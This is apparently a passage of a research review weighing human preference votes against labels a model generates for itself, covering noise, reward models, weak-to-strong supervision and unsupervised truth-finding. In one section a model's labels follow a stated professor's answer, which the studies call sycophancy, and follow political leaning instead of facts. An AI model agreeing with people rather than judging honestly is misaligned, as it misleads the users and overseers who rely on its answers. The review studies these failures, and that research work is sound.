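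On GSM8K, by contrast, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points over a prompt without examples, but accuracy then levelled off near 61%. With gold labels, it kept rising, to about 68% with 16 examples. Gold labels presumably add the extra seven points by showing what counts as a correct solution, including whether an error in the intermediate steps matters.

The random examples probably help largely by showing the model the answer format. Without demonstrations, Wen and colleagues' Llama models scored about 50% on Alpaca, no better than guessing. Their prompts also ended in a stray space. Llama normally treats the space before a word as part of the word, so when the prompt already ends in a space, the most likely continuation is a number. For example, the model continues "The capital of France is" with Paris, but with a space at the end it starts giving a distance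 in kilometres. One example that ends in "True" or "False" shows the model what kind of answer to give, whichever label the example has. Removing the space improved prompts with random labels more than prompts without examples, so the original format may have made random labels look worse than they are. This could partly explain why random errors did so badly in Wen and colleagues' test.

If labels barely matter in Alpaca prompts, noisy human labels can't explain much there. Random labels are right half the time and single votes perhaps 74% of the time, but switching between them changed the score by at most a point. Going from 74% to 80% is unlikely to change it much more. Noise in Alpaca's test labels could hide part of an effect, but it couldn't hide a large effect unless scores are close to the test's ceiling. If the test labels are right 83% of the time, one point of measured accuracy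 corresponds to about 1.5 points of true accuracy.

The evidence that consistent labels beat human votes on Alpaca therefore comes from the fine-tuning results. When labels are used in prompts, the clearest evidence that good ones help comes from arithmetic, where annotators have the least to disagree about.

### What fine-tuning averages out

Labels can matter more in fine-tuning than in prompting, because each one changes the model's weights. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) includes a task in which a model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the start, but has to answer "No" when it does. Prompting alone worked badly with the swapped answers, and fine-tuning worked much better. A fine-tuned model is therefore more likely than a prompted one to learn the labels it is given, including their errors.

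Random errors are an exception because they have no consistent direction, so they cancel out as the data grow. A third explanation, then, is that random errors put single votes at a disadvantage in a small training set, and this disadvantage should fade in a large one.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. The researchers flipped some of the labels in a set of positive and negative reviews, fine-tuned three models on them, and measured accuracy:

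| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Llama-2, the largest of the three, lost 2.5 points with 20% of the labels flipped and gained one with 30%. The gain must be due to chance, so single runs evidently vary by a few points. At the error rate estimated for preference votes, random noise might lower the score of a model of this kind by a few points or not at all, at least on a familiar task like telling good reviews from bad. The gap between votes and ICM's labels on Alpaca is also 2.5 points.

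Earlier studies that the paper reviews help explain this robustness. Neural networks tend to learn clean patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so stopping training early limits the damage. LoRA, which Wen and colleagues used on Alpaca, fine-tunes only a small set of added weights. It also withstands label noise better than full fine-tuning, apparently because it leaves less capacity for memorising. But one study found that BERT, an older language model, coped with artificial random noise but did much worse with realistic errors, which are more likely on some items than on others.

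### Students that outperform their supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known work on models that learn from faulty labels. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the human supervisors. They fine-tuned the small model on gold labels, had it label new items, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The larger model nearly always became more accurate than the small one.

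"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained strong student models on a weaker supervisor's labels. It measured how much this closed the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that of the same student trained on gold labels. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Students improved on their supervisors least when judging which reply is better, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap on the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models.

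On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues improved results by rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. ICM goes further in the same direction and ignores the outside labels altogether.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of label errors at equal accuracy. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions. Supervisor classifiers labeled the training data for a student classifier but could use only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly. After training on 13,000 of these labels, the student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the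 accuracy was the same, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

Wen and colleagues found the opposite, that random errors were worse. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since 13,000 labels are enough for random errors to cancel out, but an Alpaca prompt holds only 160. The source of the errors also matters. Burns and colleagues' student model copied a weaker model's errors, which it would otherwise have avoided. A model that copies its own errors gets neither better nor worse. With enough data, labels with random errors could therefore be better for training than equally accurate labels from the model itself.

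Errors with a simple pattern are especially easy to copy. In another test, Burns and colleagues mislabeled the longest items in a dataset, and students learned these errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. A crowd's taste for longer replies is the kind of pattern a student would learn quickly. On the ChatGPT data, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason not to train the student for too long on weak labels.

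This evidence makes random error a plausible reason why human votes came second in fine-tuning on Alpaca. The 2,048 training items probably come from only about 1,000 votes, one for each mirror-image pair. Under the noise bound discussed earlier, these votes are worth roughly 230 clean labels, so few that random errors may not cancel out. The voters' shared habits are a less likely reason, since the test labels reflect them too.

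## What direct comparisons of human and model labels found

The claim that consistent labels beat human votes on Alpaca depends on one experiment. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on 2,048 Alpaca items and tested it on 933 others, for which the gold label was the majority of four human votes. They tried training labels from three sources:

| Training labels | Accuracy on Alpaca |
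|---|---|
| One human vote per item | 65.5 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 65.2 ± 0.5 |
| ICM, using Llama itself | 68.0 ± 0.7 |

They describe ICM as substantially better than human labels here, which is a strong word for a lead of 2.5 points.

### How much of the lead could be luck

The ± figures give the spread over three training runs, all tested on the same 933 items. They make luck in training an unlikely explanation, but they can't show whether ICM would also have led on 933 different items. For a score of about 66%, the standard error from the choice of test items is

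$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{933}} \approx 0.0155$$

or about a point and a half.

The gap between two models' scores can be more precise than the scores themselves because both models answered the same items. Only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the gap. If these make up 10% of the test, the standard error of the gap is about 1.0 point, and if they make up 20%, it is about 1.5 points.

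The 933 items probably include some pairs twice, though, because AlpacaFarm's four-vote labels cover only about 650 pairs. If the test labels come from there, at least 283 items must repeat another item's pair with the claim reversed, and there may be as few as 467 different pairs. A model that prefers reply A will usually answer both claims in line with that preference, so the second adds little information. With 467 pairs, the standard error of the gap rises to between 1.5 and 2.1 points.

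ICM's lead is therefore between 1.2 and 2.4 standard errors. It may well be real, in which case errors in the test labels would make it look smaller than it is. But a different set of test items could plausibly have shown no lead.

The experiment also has no model trained on majority labels. If the human labels did worse because of random error in single votes, a model trained on the majority of three or five votes should match ICM.

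### Tasks with checkable answers

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues compared ICM with gold labels instead of crowd votes. ICM reached 77.0% on GSM8K, with the smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, about the same as with gold labels. ICM had little room to do better, because the training and test labels come from the same source, so the gold training labels contain no errors when measured against the test labels. The fact that ICM did no worse is more informative, since its forerunner, contrast-consistent search, reached only 67.0% and 63.0%, even when the researchers used the better of the two possible readings of its output.

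The TruthfulQA score benefits from the leak described earlier, in which the consistency rule uses gold labels to decide which answers must share a label. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that when the rule ties London, Rome and Moscow together as answers to the same question, labelling them all true produces an obviously contradictory prompt. These labels may then be harder for the model to predict from one another, which pushes ICM towards "all false", the correct choice. The leak probably doesn't account for most of the score, since Wen and colleagues' run without any consistency rule was only moderately less accurate. But the GSM8K result, where the rule has no such leak, is better evidence that a model's own labels can be as useful as an answer key.

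These public datasets may also have been in Llama's training data. Wen and colleagues can't check this, but they consider it less worrying because the base models scored only about 60% on TruthfulQA and 48% on GSM8K without demonstrations. However, Shrivastava and colleagues gained about 13 and 10 points on these datasets by adding four examples with random labels, which contain no information about the answers. The low scores therefore partly reflect a prompt that left the task unclear, and the model may have learned more of the answers than they suggest.

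Another task used the Blog Authorship Corpus, a collection of blog posts with the bloggers' self-reported gender, so people's answers could be checked. Wen and colleagues paired posts by men with posts by women and asked which post in each pair was more likely to be by a man. Five freelancers, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing, labelled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time. Llama reached about 80% with either ICM's labels or gold labels.

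The freelancers did even worse on the 48 training pairs, with 53.8% accuracy. This figure fits 129 correct votes out of 240 (five on each pair), and random guessing would score at least that high about one time in seven. Taking the majority vote on each pair wouldn't have helped much. Even if each person were right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority of five would be right on only 68% of pairs.

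People do worse here because they don't know the answer, while Llama seems to have picked up differences in writing that they can't see. Llama may not need ICM to use this knowledge. Shrivastava and colleagues' model scored about 75% with no demonstrations and about 78% with gold labels. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the score with no demonstrations was about 65%. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why the two no-demonstration scores differ, but they suspect the prompt format.

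Wen and colleagues remark that the human labels on this task were perfectly consistent despite their low accuracy. If annotators pick one post from each pair, their labels are automatically consistent, because a single choice can't contradict itself. Obeying the logical rule is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

### Training a chatbot

In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Wen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of labels for training a chatbot. They trained one reward model on ICM labels and another on the human labels that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. The ICM reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, and the human-label reward model scored 72.2%. The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained with the ICM reward model won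 60% of head-to-head comparisons against the other assistant.

Both assistants were far from finished. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised one. Comparing the two assistants therefore shows which labels were more useful early in training, and the answer may be different later.

In the current version of the paper, which uses Claude 4 Sonnet, the assistant trained with ICM's labels no longer leads the one trained with production human labels overall. It did as well on average, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

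The judge in both versions was another Anthropic reward model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first case and Claude 4 Opus in the second. It presumably learned from human labels much like those in the human-supervised arm, which could favour that arm. But it also belongs to the same family of models that produced ICM's labels, so its scores may lean the same way as those labels. It is unclear which effect is larger. Ratings from people who had no part in the training would be a more independent check.

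The current version also reports RewardBench scores for reward models trained on 512 or about 5,000 pairs of replies. With ICM's labels, the larger training set raised the average score from 63% to 69% for models built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 74% to 79% for those built on Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues emphasise that 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat 512 labelled by humans, by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet.

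This comparison gives ICM ten times as much data. That is fair if human labels are scarce and unlabelled pairs are plentiful, but it doesn't show which labels are better. The reported lead of 6% implies that Sonnet scored 73–75% with 512 human labels, about the same as the 74% it reached with 512 labels from ICM.

With 5,000 labels of each kind, ICM labels did slightly better than human labels with Haiku, but human labels did better with Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two difficult parts of the test, one on chat and one on maths. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these, but Sonnet reached 66% with 5,000 human labels. Wen and colleagues explain that self-generated labels can't give a model knowledge it doesn't already have. They still expect unsupervised methods to do better once models are broadly superhuman, though in this experiment the stronger model gained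 more from human labels.

### Moral judgement

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, using four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and two datasets that treat disagreement differently.

Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million crowd judgements of everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Its makers present it as a record of what participants thought and don't claim that the judgements are correct. On a sample of 2,024 items, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models. Fine-tuning on these labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the models.

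Annotators for ETHICS, the second dataset, were tested. Several people relabeled the items, which had to meet thresholds for agreement (four out of five, for example), and ambiguous items were discarded. Alizadeh and colleagues used about a thousand items from each of four areas: commonsense morality, duties, justice and utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are. Models fine-tuned on human labels were more accurate than ICM's labels. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed most of this gap, and models trained on the two kinds of labels did about equally well on most tasks.

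Human labels thus did better on the dataset with less disagreement, as one would expect if random error had been making them less useful. But Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on the human labels and base models on ICM's labels. The Llama chat models were about eight points more accurate than the base models on Norm Bank before any fine-tuning, which may have favored the human labels. Chat models may also gain less from further training because they have already been trained to answer in a particular way. A small lead for either set of labels could therefore come from the choice of starting model.

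Norm Bank also includes material from the commonsense part of ETHICS, so the two datasets are less distinct than they seem. The results varied more between the four areas than between the two kinds of labels. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on the utilitarian comparisons. Some of these comparisons require fine distinctions, such as whether a game of hide and seek is more pleasant when the younger brother giggles throughout or when it tires him out enough to nap. People had agreed on these items, but the small Llama's labels were only a little better than guesses.

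Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and counted how often a model failed to affirm a group's right. The failure rate was 4.1% with ICM, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chat models. The test did not compare ICM with human labels, and its design suits ICM. If every statement ought to be affirmed, a method that labels everything "True" gets a perfect score, and ICM tends to give every statement the same label when no logical rule prevents it.

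### Predicting what a group of people would say

The newest direct comparison uses human labels with much less random error. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) asked a model to predict the views of a stated group, such as how most people in Jordan answered a survey question. The gold label is the group's majority answer (the population reading of ground truth), so one respondent's mistake hardly affects it. Feng also worked on the original ICM paper.

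They had the base version of Llama 3.1 70B label examples for each group with ICM and put these into a prompt for the chat version of the same model. For comparison, they gave the chat model the same examples with gold labels:

| Task | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers by country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Survey answers by US political affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Which reply a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
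| Written answers representing a political group (score out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. The country task has 180 questions for each of 13 countries, or 2,340 answers to predict, so a half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The third task is the closest to Alpaca, since the model chooses between two replies. But it specifies whose taste counts, for example users who want short answers with the facts first. This should remove much of the disagreement over length among ordinary annotators, and ICM has no lead on this task.

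On the two survey tasks, demonstrations with randomly placed errors did about eight points worse than demonstrations with ICM's labels, even though both sets had the same measured accuracy. Wen and colleagues had found something similar on Alpaca, where the noise in single votes makes it hard to match accuracies fairly. Pooled survey answers largely avoid that problem. Randomly altered labels are still a poor substitute for human votes, because real voters don't err at random across all items.

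ICM looks weaker across the six models that Mahbub and colleagues tested, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It beat gold labels in 8 of 24 combinations of model and task, compared with the 12 or so wins expected if the two methods were equally good. On the country task, ICM gave every model except the largest only about half to two-thirds of the benefit of gold labels. The smallest model performed worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four tasks.

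### Larger training sets and failed reruns

Shrivastava and colleagues' results raise doubts about the lead of the model's own labels on Alpaca, even at the original size. With about 2,000 training items, their best method recovered 91–99% of the gain from gold labels across Alpaca, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. They don't say how many people ranked each pair of Alpaca replies, but they used the same data as Wen and colleagues, whose training items have one vote each. "Gold" on Alpaca therefore almost certainly means single votes, and a recovery under 100% means that the model's own labels did slightly worse than those votes.

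Shrivastava and colleagues' experiment differed from the original in that it used bootstrapping with repaired contradictions instead of ICM, and its prompts didn't have the stray space that may have lowered the original scores. Still, a similar method on the same data matched human votes without beating them.

The gap became much wider with about 30,000 items, since the unsupervised methods didn't share the ten-point gain that gold labels brought. On Alpaca, the labels at this scale must also be mostly single votes, since only about 650 pairs have four. The same kind of vote that lost to ICM in a small training set thus clearly beat self-generated labels in a large one. (Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM itself at this size, so it might have done better than the simpler methods.)

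Random error would produce such a reversal. If each vote appears in two mirror-image items, 30,000 items contain about 15,000 votes. By the noise bound used earlier, these are equivalent to roughly 3,400 clean labels, compared with about 230 for the original training set. A model with that many labels can learn what voters have in common despite their random errors.

However, fine-tuning on GSM8K's gold labels also improved by about ten points, and those labels contain little random error to average out. The model may have learned more about the task from more examples, as Shrivastava and colleagues suggest. On Alpaca, it may also have learned the crowd's habits, which raise its score against the test labels. Noise could therefore explain the reversal, but it isn't the only possible explanation.

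If the model trained on single votes started near 65.5%, a gain of ten points would take it to about 75%. That would be impossible if the labels on most Alpaca test items were as random as coin flips, so the scores of 65.5% and 68.0% were probably well below the highest achievable score.

ICM's reliability is also in doubt. Besides the collapse on Alpaca described earlier, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the accuracy of ICM's labels on the gender task rose to about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%, well short of the 80% in the original paper. Other researchers told them of similar problems. On Alpaca, stopping at the right moment would have saved a good set of labels, but finding that moment requires gold labels, which an unsupervised method isn't supposed to have.

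Wen and colleagues were sceptical of their results at first, so they copied the data into a file without labels and reran the search. One of them also reproduced the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. Alizadeh and colleagues and Mahbub and colleagues have since obtained good labels from ICM on other datasets. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring set of labels, which requires no human answers and may protect against some bad runs. Nobody outside the original team has yet reported repeating ICM's lead over human votes on Alpaca.

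Canavan and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Shrivastava's, say ICM matches gold labels for small training sets, but argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are.

### Do human labels lose where they are noisiest?

The comparisons suggest that they often do, with some awkward exceptions:

| Task | Human labels in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Author gender | Barely better than chance | Model labels far ahead |
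| Alpaca, about 2,000 items | One vote per item | ICM ahead by 2.5 points, bootstrapping slightly behind |
| Norm Bank | Crowd judgements | Level, or model labels slightly ahead |
| Opinions of groups | Majority answers | About level with the largest model |
| ETHICS | Crowd judgements, ambiguous items removed | Level, or human labels slightly ahead |
| Reward model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, 5,000 pairs | Production labels | Model labels slightly ahead |
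| Reward model, Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 pairs | Production labels | Human labels ahead |
| Alpaca, about 30,000 items | One vote per item | Human labels ahead of the simpler methods |

Model labels did best where human labels were least accurate, and had no clear lead where researchers had pooled the votes or removed the disputed items. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because training labels made by the same careful process as the test labels are nearly perfect by the test's standard, so no other labels can beat them by much. Model labels can only do better where the human training labels differ from the test labels, for whatever reason.

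On the gender task, the annotators did poorly because they had too little to go on. Better instructions or more votes would not have brought them close to 80%. Disagreement over taste, the usual problem with preference votes, played no part. The task is therefore good evidence that a model can contain knowledge its annotators lack, but it does little to show that noisy votes explain the result on Alpaca.

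Errors in the human labels can't alone explain the reward model results. Haiku and Sonnet trained on the same 5,000 human labels, with the same errors, but ICM did better than the human labels with Haiku and worse with Sonnet. A more capable model may learn more from imperfect labels, perhaps because it recognises more easily what the correct ones have in common.

A model's advantage over people doesn't always grow with the difficulty of agreeing on an answer. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people and a language model each named concepts that another model had learned, based on words associated with each concept. In blind ratings, the language model's name beat the human one with a probability of 0.62. The gap was smallest for concepts whose words didn't fit together well, at 0.22 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.52 for the clearest concepts. This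 is the opposite of what we would expect if people lose mainly when a task is unclear. However, writing a name is a different task from choosing a label, and the gap may have been small for incoherent concepts because nobody can name them well.

GPT-4o's majority labels on Alpaca should contain few random errors, so their low score is another problem for the noise explanation.

None of these comparisons varied the number of votes per item. A more direct test would train the same base model on one, three and five human votes per item, and on its own labels, with both small and large training sets. If human labels lose because of random error, the model's own labels should have the largest lead over single votes in the small set, and that lead should shrink as the number of votes or items grows. MultiPref has four votes per pair and is large enough to try most of this.

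## When consistent labels are consistently wrong

Wen and colleagues designed one task so that ICM would fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and kept only pairs in which exactly one poem mentions the word "sun". In the gold labels, that poem is always the better one. They gave Llama 3.1 70B no hint of this preference and asked it only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

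Checking for contradictions doesn't help here, because labels that always prefer the longer poem, or the one with more rhymes, are as free of contradictions as labels that follow the sun rule. With 1,000 pairs to label, $2^{1000}$ sets of labels are logically consistent. Mutual predictability, the other part of ICM's score, removes most of these because they follow no pattern, but it leaves every simple rule that a model can pick up from examples. The search then tends to settle on the rule with the most *salience*, meaning the one the model applies most readily when it sees the task. For choosing the better of two poems, that is presumably some mixture of rhythm, imagery and originality rather than the sun rule.

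Qiu and colleagues describe this preference in terms of description length. The more probable a set of labels is under a base model, the less information it takes to encode them using that model. ICM and similar methods therefore search for the labels with the shortest description. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is the best approach available without labels, because a model trained on an enormous amount of text is the closest approximation anyone has to the process that produces such data. That is a good reason to expect success with arithmetic or common ideas of helpfulness, but not to expect a model to guess one person's fondness for the sun.

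More unlabelled poems wouldn't help either, because the competing rules fit any number of pairs equally well. Votes from the person who loves the sun would help, even careless ones. Suppose a learner starts out thinking the sun rule a million times less likely than a rule that prefers rhyme, and the two rules choose different poems in half the pairs. If the votes are right 74% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for single preference votes, each vote on a pair where the rules differ favours the sun rule by an average of

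$$(0.74 - 0.26)\,\ln\frac{0.74}{0.26} \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

Odds of a million to one are 13.8 nats, so overcoming them takes about 28 such votes, or 55 votes in all. A language model may need more votes than this ideal learner. Still, labels that are wrong a quarter of the time can carry information about what particular people want, and a model that lacks this information can't make up for it by being consistent.

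The person could also mention the sun in the prompt. In the comparison of opinions described earlier, researchers told Llama 3.1 70B whose taste counted, and ICM's labels did about as well as gold ones. But people can't always say what they want, and votes can reveal preferences that nobody thought to write down.

### The objection to contrast-consistent search

Researchers had made much the same objection to ICM's forerunner, contrast-consistent search. That method takes a question $q_i$ and forms two texts, $x_i^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x_i^-$ with the answer "No". It then trains a small classifier $p$ on a language model's activations to make this quantity as small as possible, summed over all questions:

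$$\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. The hope was that few features of a question other than the true answer would behave like this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a classifier can get the best possible score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. Take a feature $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. The two values always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists. Which classifier training finds depends on which features are most prominent in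 the activations, and truth may not be among them.

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods did well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and the classifiers often separated the prompts by the added word instead, perfectly in many runs.

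In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The classifiers now predicted Alice's opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues point out that the classifiers may just have detected whether the word "positive" appeared twice. In another experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic but always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the classifiers trained by contrast-consistent search matched her wrong answers on companies while doing well on other topics. They differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the right answers.

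Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability solves this problem. Mutual predictability does deal with most of the features in the proof. Labels based on whether the number of letters is even are logically consistent, for example, but a language model could hardly predict them from examples. However, it could easily predict labels based on bananas or on Alice's opinion. ICM probably avoids labeling by bananas because the prompt contains a question about the review, so the model's first labels will follow the review and later labels will follow the first ones.

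That protection is weaker when the unwanted feature resembles an answer to the question. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later methods would avoid the most trivial distractions but would still fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from its predictions of what someone else believes. To predict text from the internet, a model needs to represent the views of political groups, cultures and famous people. These views can also be internally consistent, so more consistency tests may not exclude them.

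### When another feature is more salient

Canavan and colleagues tested this prediction in February 2026. They didn't run ICM itself or any method that uses fine-tuning, but they included bootstrapping, its cheaper relative. They also tested classifiers trained on activations, including contrast-consistent search. Every dataset had a second feature unrelated to the right answer:

| Question in the prompt | Competing feature | Result |
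|---|---|---|
| Which maths solution is correct? | A professor's stated answer | Most methods lose more than 10 points |
| Which maths solution is correct? | Extra punctuation | Most stay within 5 points |
| Which maths solution is correct? | Past or future tense | Most stay within 2 points |
| Is this political statement factually correct? | Political leaning | Labels mostly follow the leaning |
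| Is this comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | Labels mostly follow toxicity at least as closely |

For the maths problems, Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of solutions from GSM8K, one correct and one incorrect. In the first version, the prompt says that a professor gave the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. They call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with people instead of judging for oneself. They suggest that accuracy falls more here than with punctuation or tense because sycophancy is more salient to the model.

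In ordinary text, a professor's answer is good evidence, so a reader who can't do the sum would be sensible to accept it. In this dataset, however, the professor is right only half the time. Agreement among the labels wouldn't reveal this, because labels that always match the professor's answer are as consistent as labels that are always correct.

The political statements come from LIAR, a collection of claims checked by the website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning. When prompted to judge whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods correctly followed the leaning. When prompted to judge whether it was factually correct, nearly all of them still followed the leaning more closely than the facts. The only exceptions were ensembles, which combine many classifiers. A fact-checker trained on such labels would consistently detect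 political leaning rather than factual accuracy.

The last dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from a news site with labels for several kinds of incivility. Most methods used to label sexual explicitness produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapping, the method most like ICM, which is some reason to think ICM might also have avoided this problem. But on LIAR, bootstrapping's labels still followed political leaning.

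A clear question in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels measure the intended property. The classifiers trained on activations may be especially vulnerable, because the prompt influences them only indirectly. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a more capable one might separate facts from politics more easily. But it may also be better at recognising political opinions, so it isn't obvious that its labels would be more accurate.

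### Confidence about claims with no agreed answer

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search for questions with a well-defined answer, such as whether cats are mammals. A dataset of preferences or opinions will contain questions without a well-defined answer. Ideally, a method would score these halfway between true and false.

Canavan and colleagues checked this with a mixture of GSM8K solutions and political claims about what ought to be the case. One claim is that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They used Llama 3.1 70B and gave every item a truth score, which is high for "true" and low for "false". A good method should spread the maths solutions widely and keep the political claims close to the middle. To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in a half-and-half mixture comes from the maths scores:

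$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

$G$ is the set of GSM8K scores, $P$ is the set of political scores, and $\mu$ is the average of each. If the two sets have the same average and the political scores are spread a quarter as widely as the GSM8K scores, the result is 94%. If both are spread equally widely, it is 50%.

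No unsupervised method reached 60%, and neither did any method that used labels from an easier task, although some of them were good at telling correct from incorrect maths solutions. If the political and maths scores have equal averages, a value below 60% means that the political scores spread at least 82% as widely as the maths scores. It can also mean that the averages differ, which happened when a method learned to tell maths from politics instead of truth from falsehood.

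*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, a post by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues about the same work, reports that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. These labels are very consistent, and many people would agree with them, but about as many would object. Nothing in the labels distinguishes this case from the maths, where the same method's consistent answers were mostly right. The researchers admit that mixing school arithmetic with political claims is artificial, but requests to a chatbot also mix factual questions with matters of opinion.

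### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined many classifiers in the hope that some would pick up the truth even if the most salient feature was something else. They chose 128 or 256 directions in the model's activations, either at random or by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. One version then weighted each classifier by whether it agreed with the others.

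The second remedy was to train a classifier on gold labels from an easy task and apply it to the harder ones. They used simple comparisons between numbers, where labels are reliable and easy to get. They also combined this with contrast-consistent search, and used the easy labels to choose which members of an ensemble to weight most heavily.

Neither remedy worked reliably. Ensembles built with PCA avoided relying on political leaning on LIAR but not on toxicity on Civil Comments. Classifiers trained only on the easy labels relied on both unwanted features. A likely reason is that comparing numbers teaches a classifier little about which feature to use later, since the comparisons contain neither politics nor insults. Taking a majority vote among classifiers doesn't help either if most of them have learned the same salient feature.

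Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. They could see that their labels followed politics because they had gold labels to compare them with, but unsupervised methods are most useful when no gold labels exist. Choosing a prompt is difficult for the same reason. In a test by Farquhar and colleagues on TruthfulQA, the classifiers became more accurate when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths. Without gold labels, a developer couldn't have known which prompt to use.

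One partial check needs no gold labels. Farquhar and colleagues recommend deliberately adding a feature to the data, as they did with Alice's opinion, and testing whether the labels depend on it. The developer knows where the feature is, so any dependence will be detectable. But this test covers only the features a developer thinks of. Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to verify whether a model interprets an instruction as they intended.

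### When models help to write the gold labels

Human labels are a useful check on a model's labels only if people reach their answers independently. To save money, developers often have annotators review a model's suggestions instead of labelling from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this affects a test.

The experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. Five crowd workers labelled each quote, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. Some groups of annotators worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The experiment had 410 annotators, including those in a partial repeat with conversations from Boston.

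Schroeder and colleagues scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and superfluous labels. If the crowd finds a theme in 30 quotes and a model finds it in 20, with 10 in common, F1 is $2 \times 10 / (30 + 20) = 0.4$. The average over the 20 themes depended heavily on who had written the gold labels:

| Gold labels | Labels under test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided crowd | GPT-4 | 0.47 |
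| Unaided crowd | Llama | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | Llama | 0.62 |
| Crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions | GPT-4 | 0.79 |
| Crowd that saw Llama's suggestions | Llama | 0.79 |

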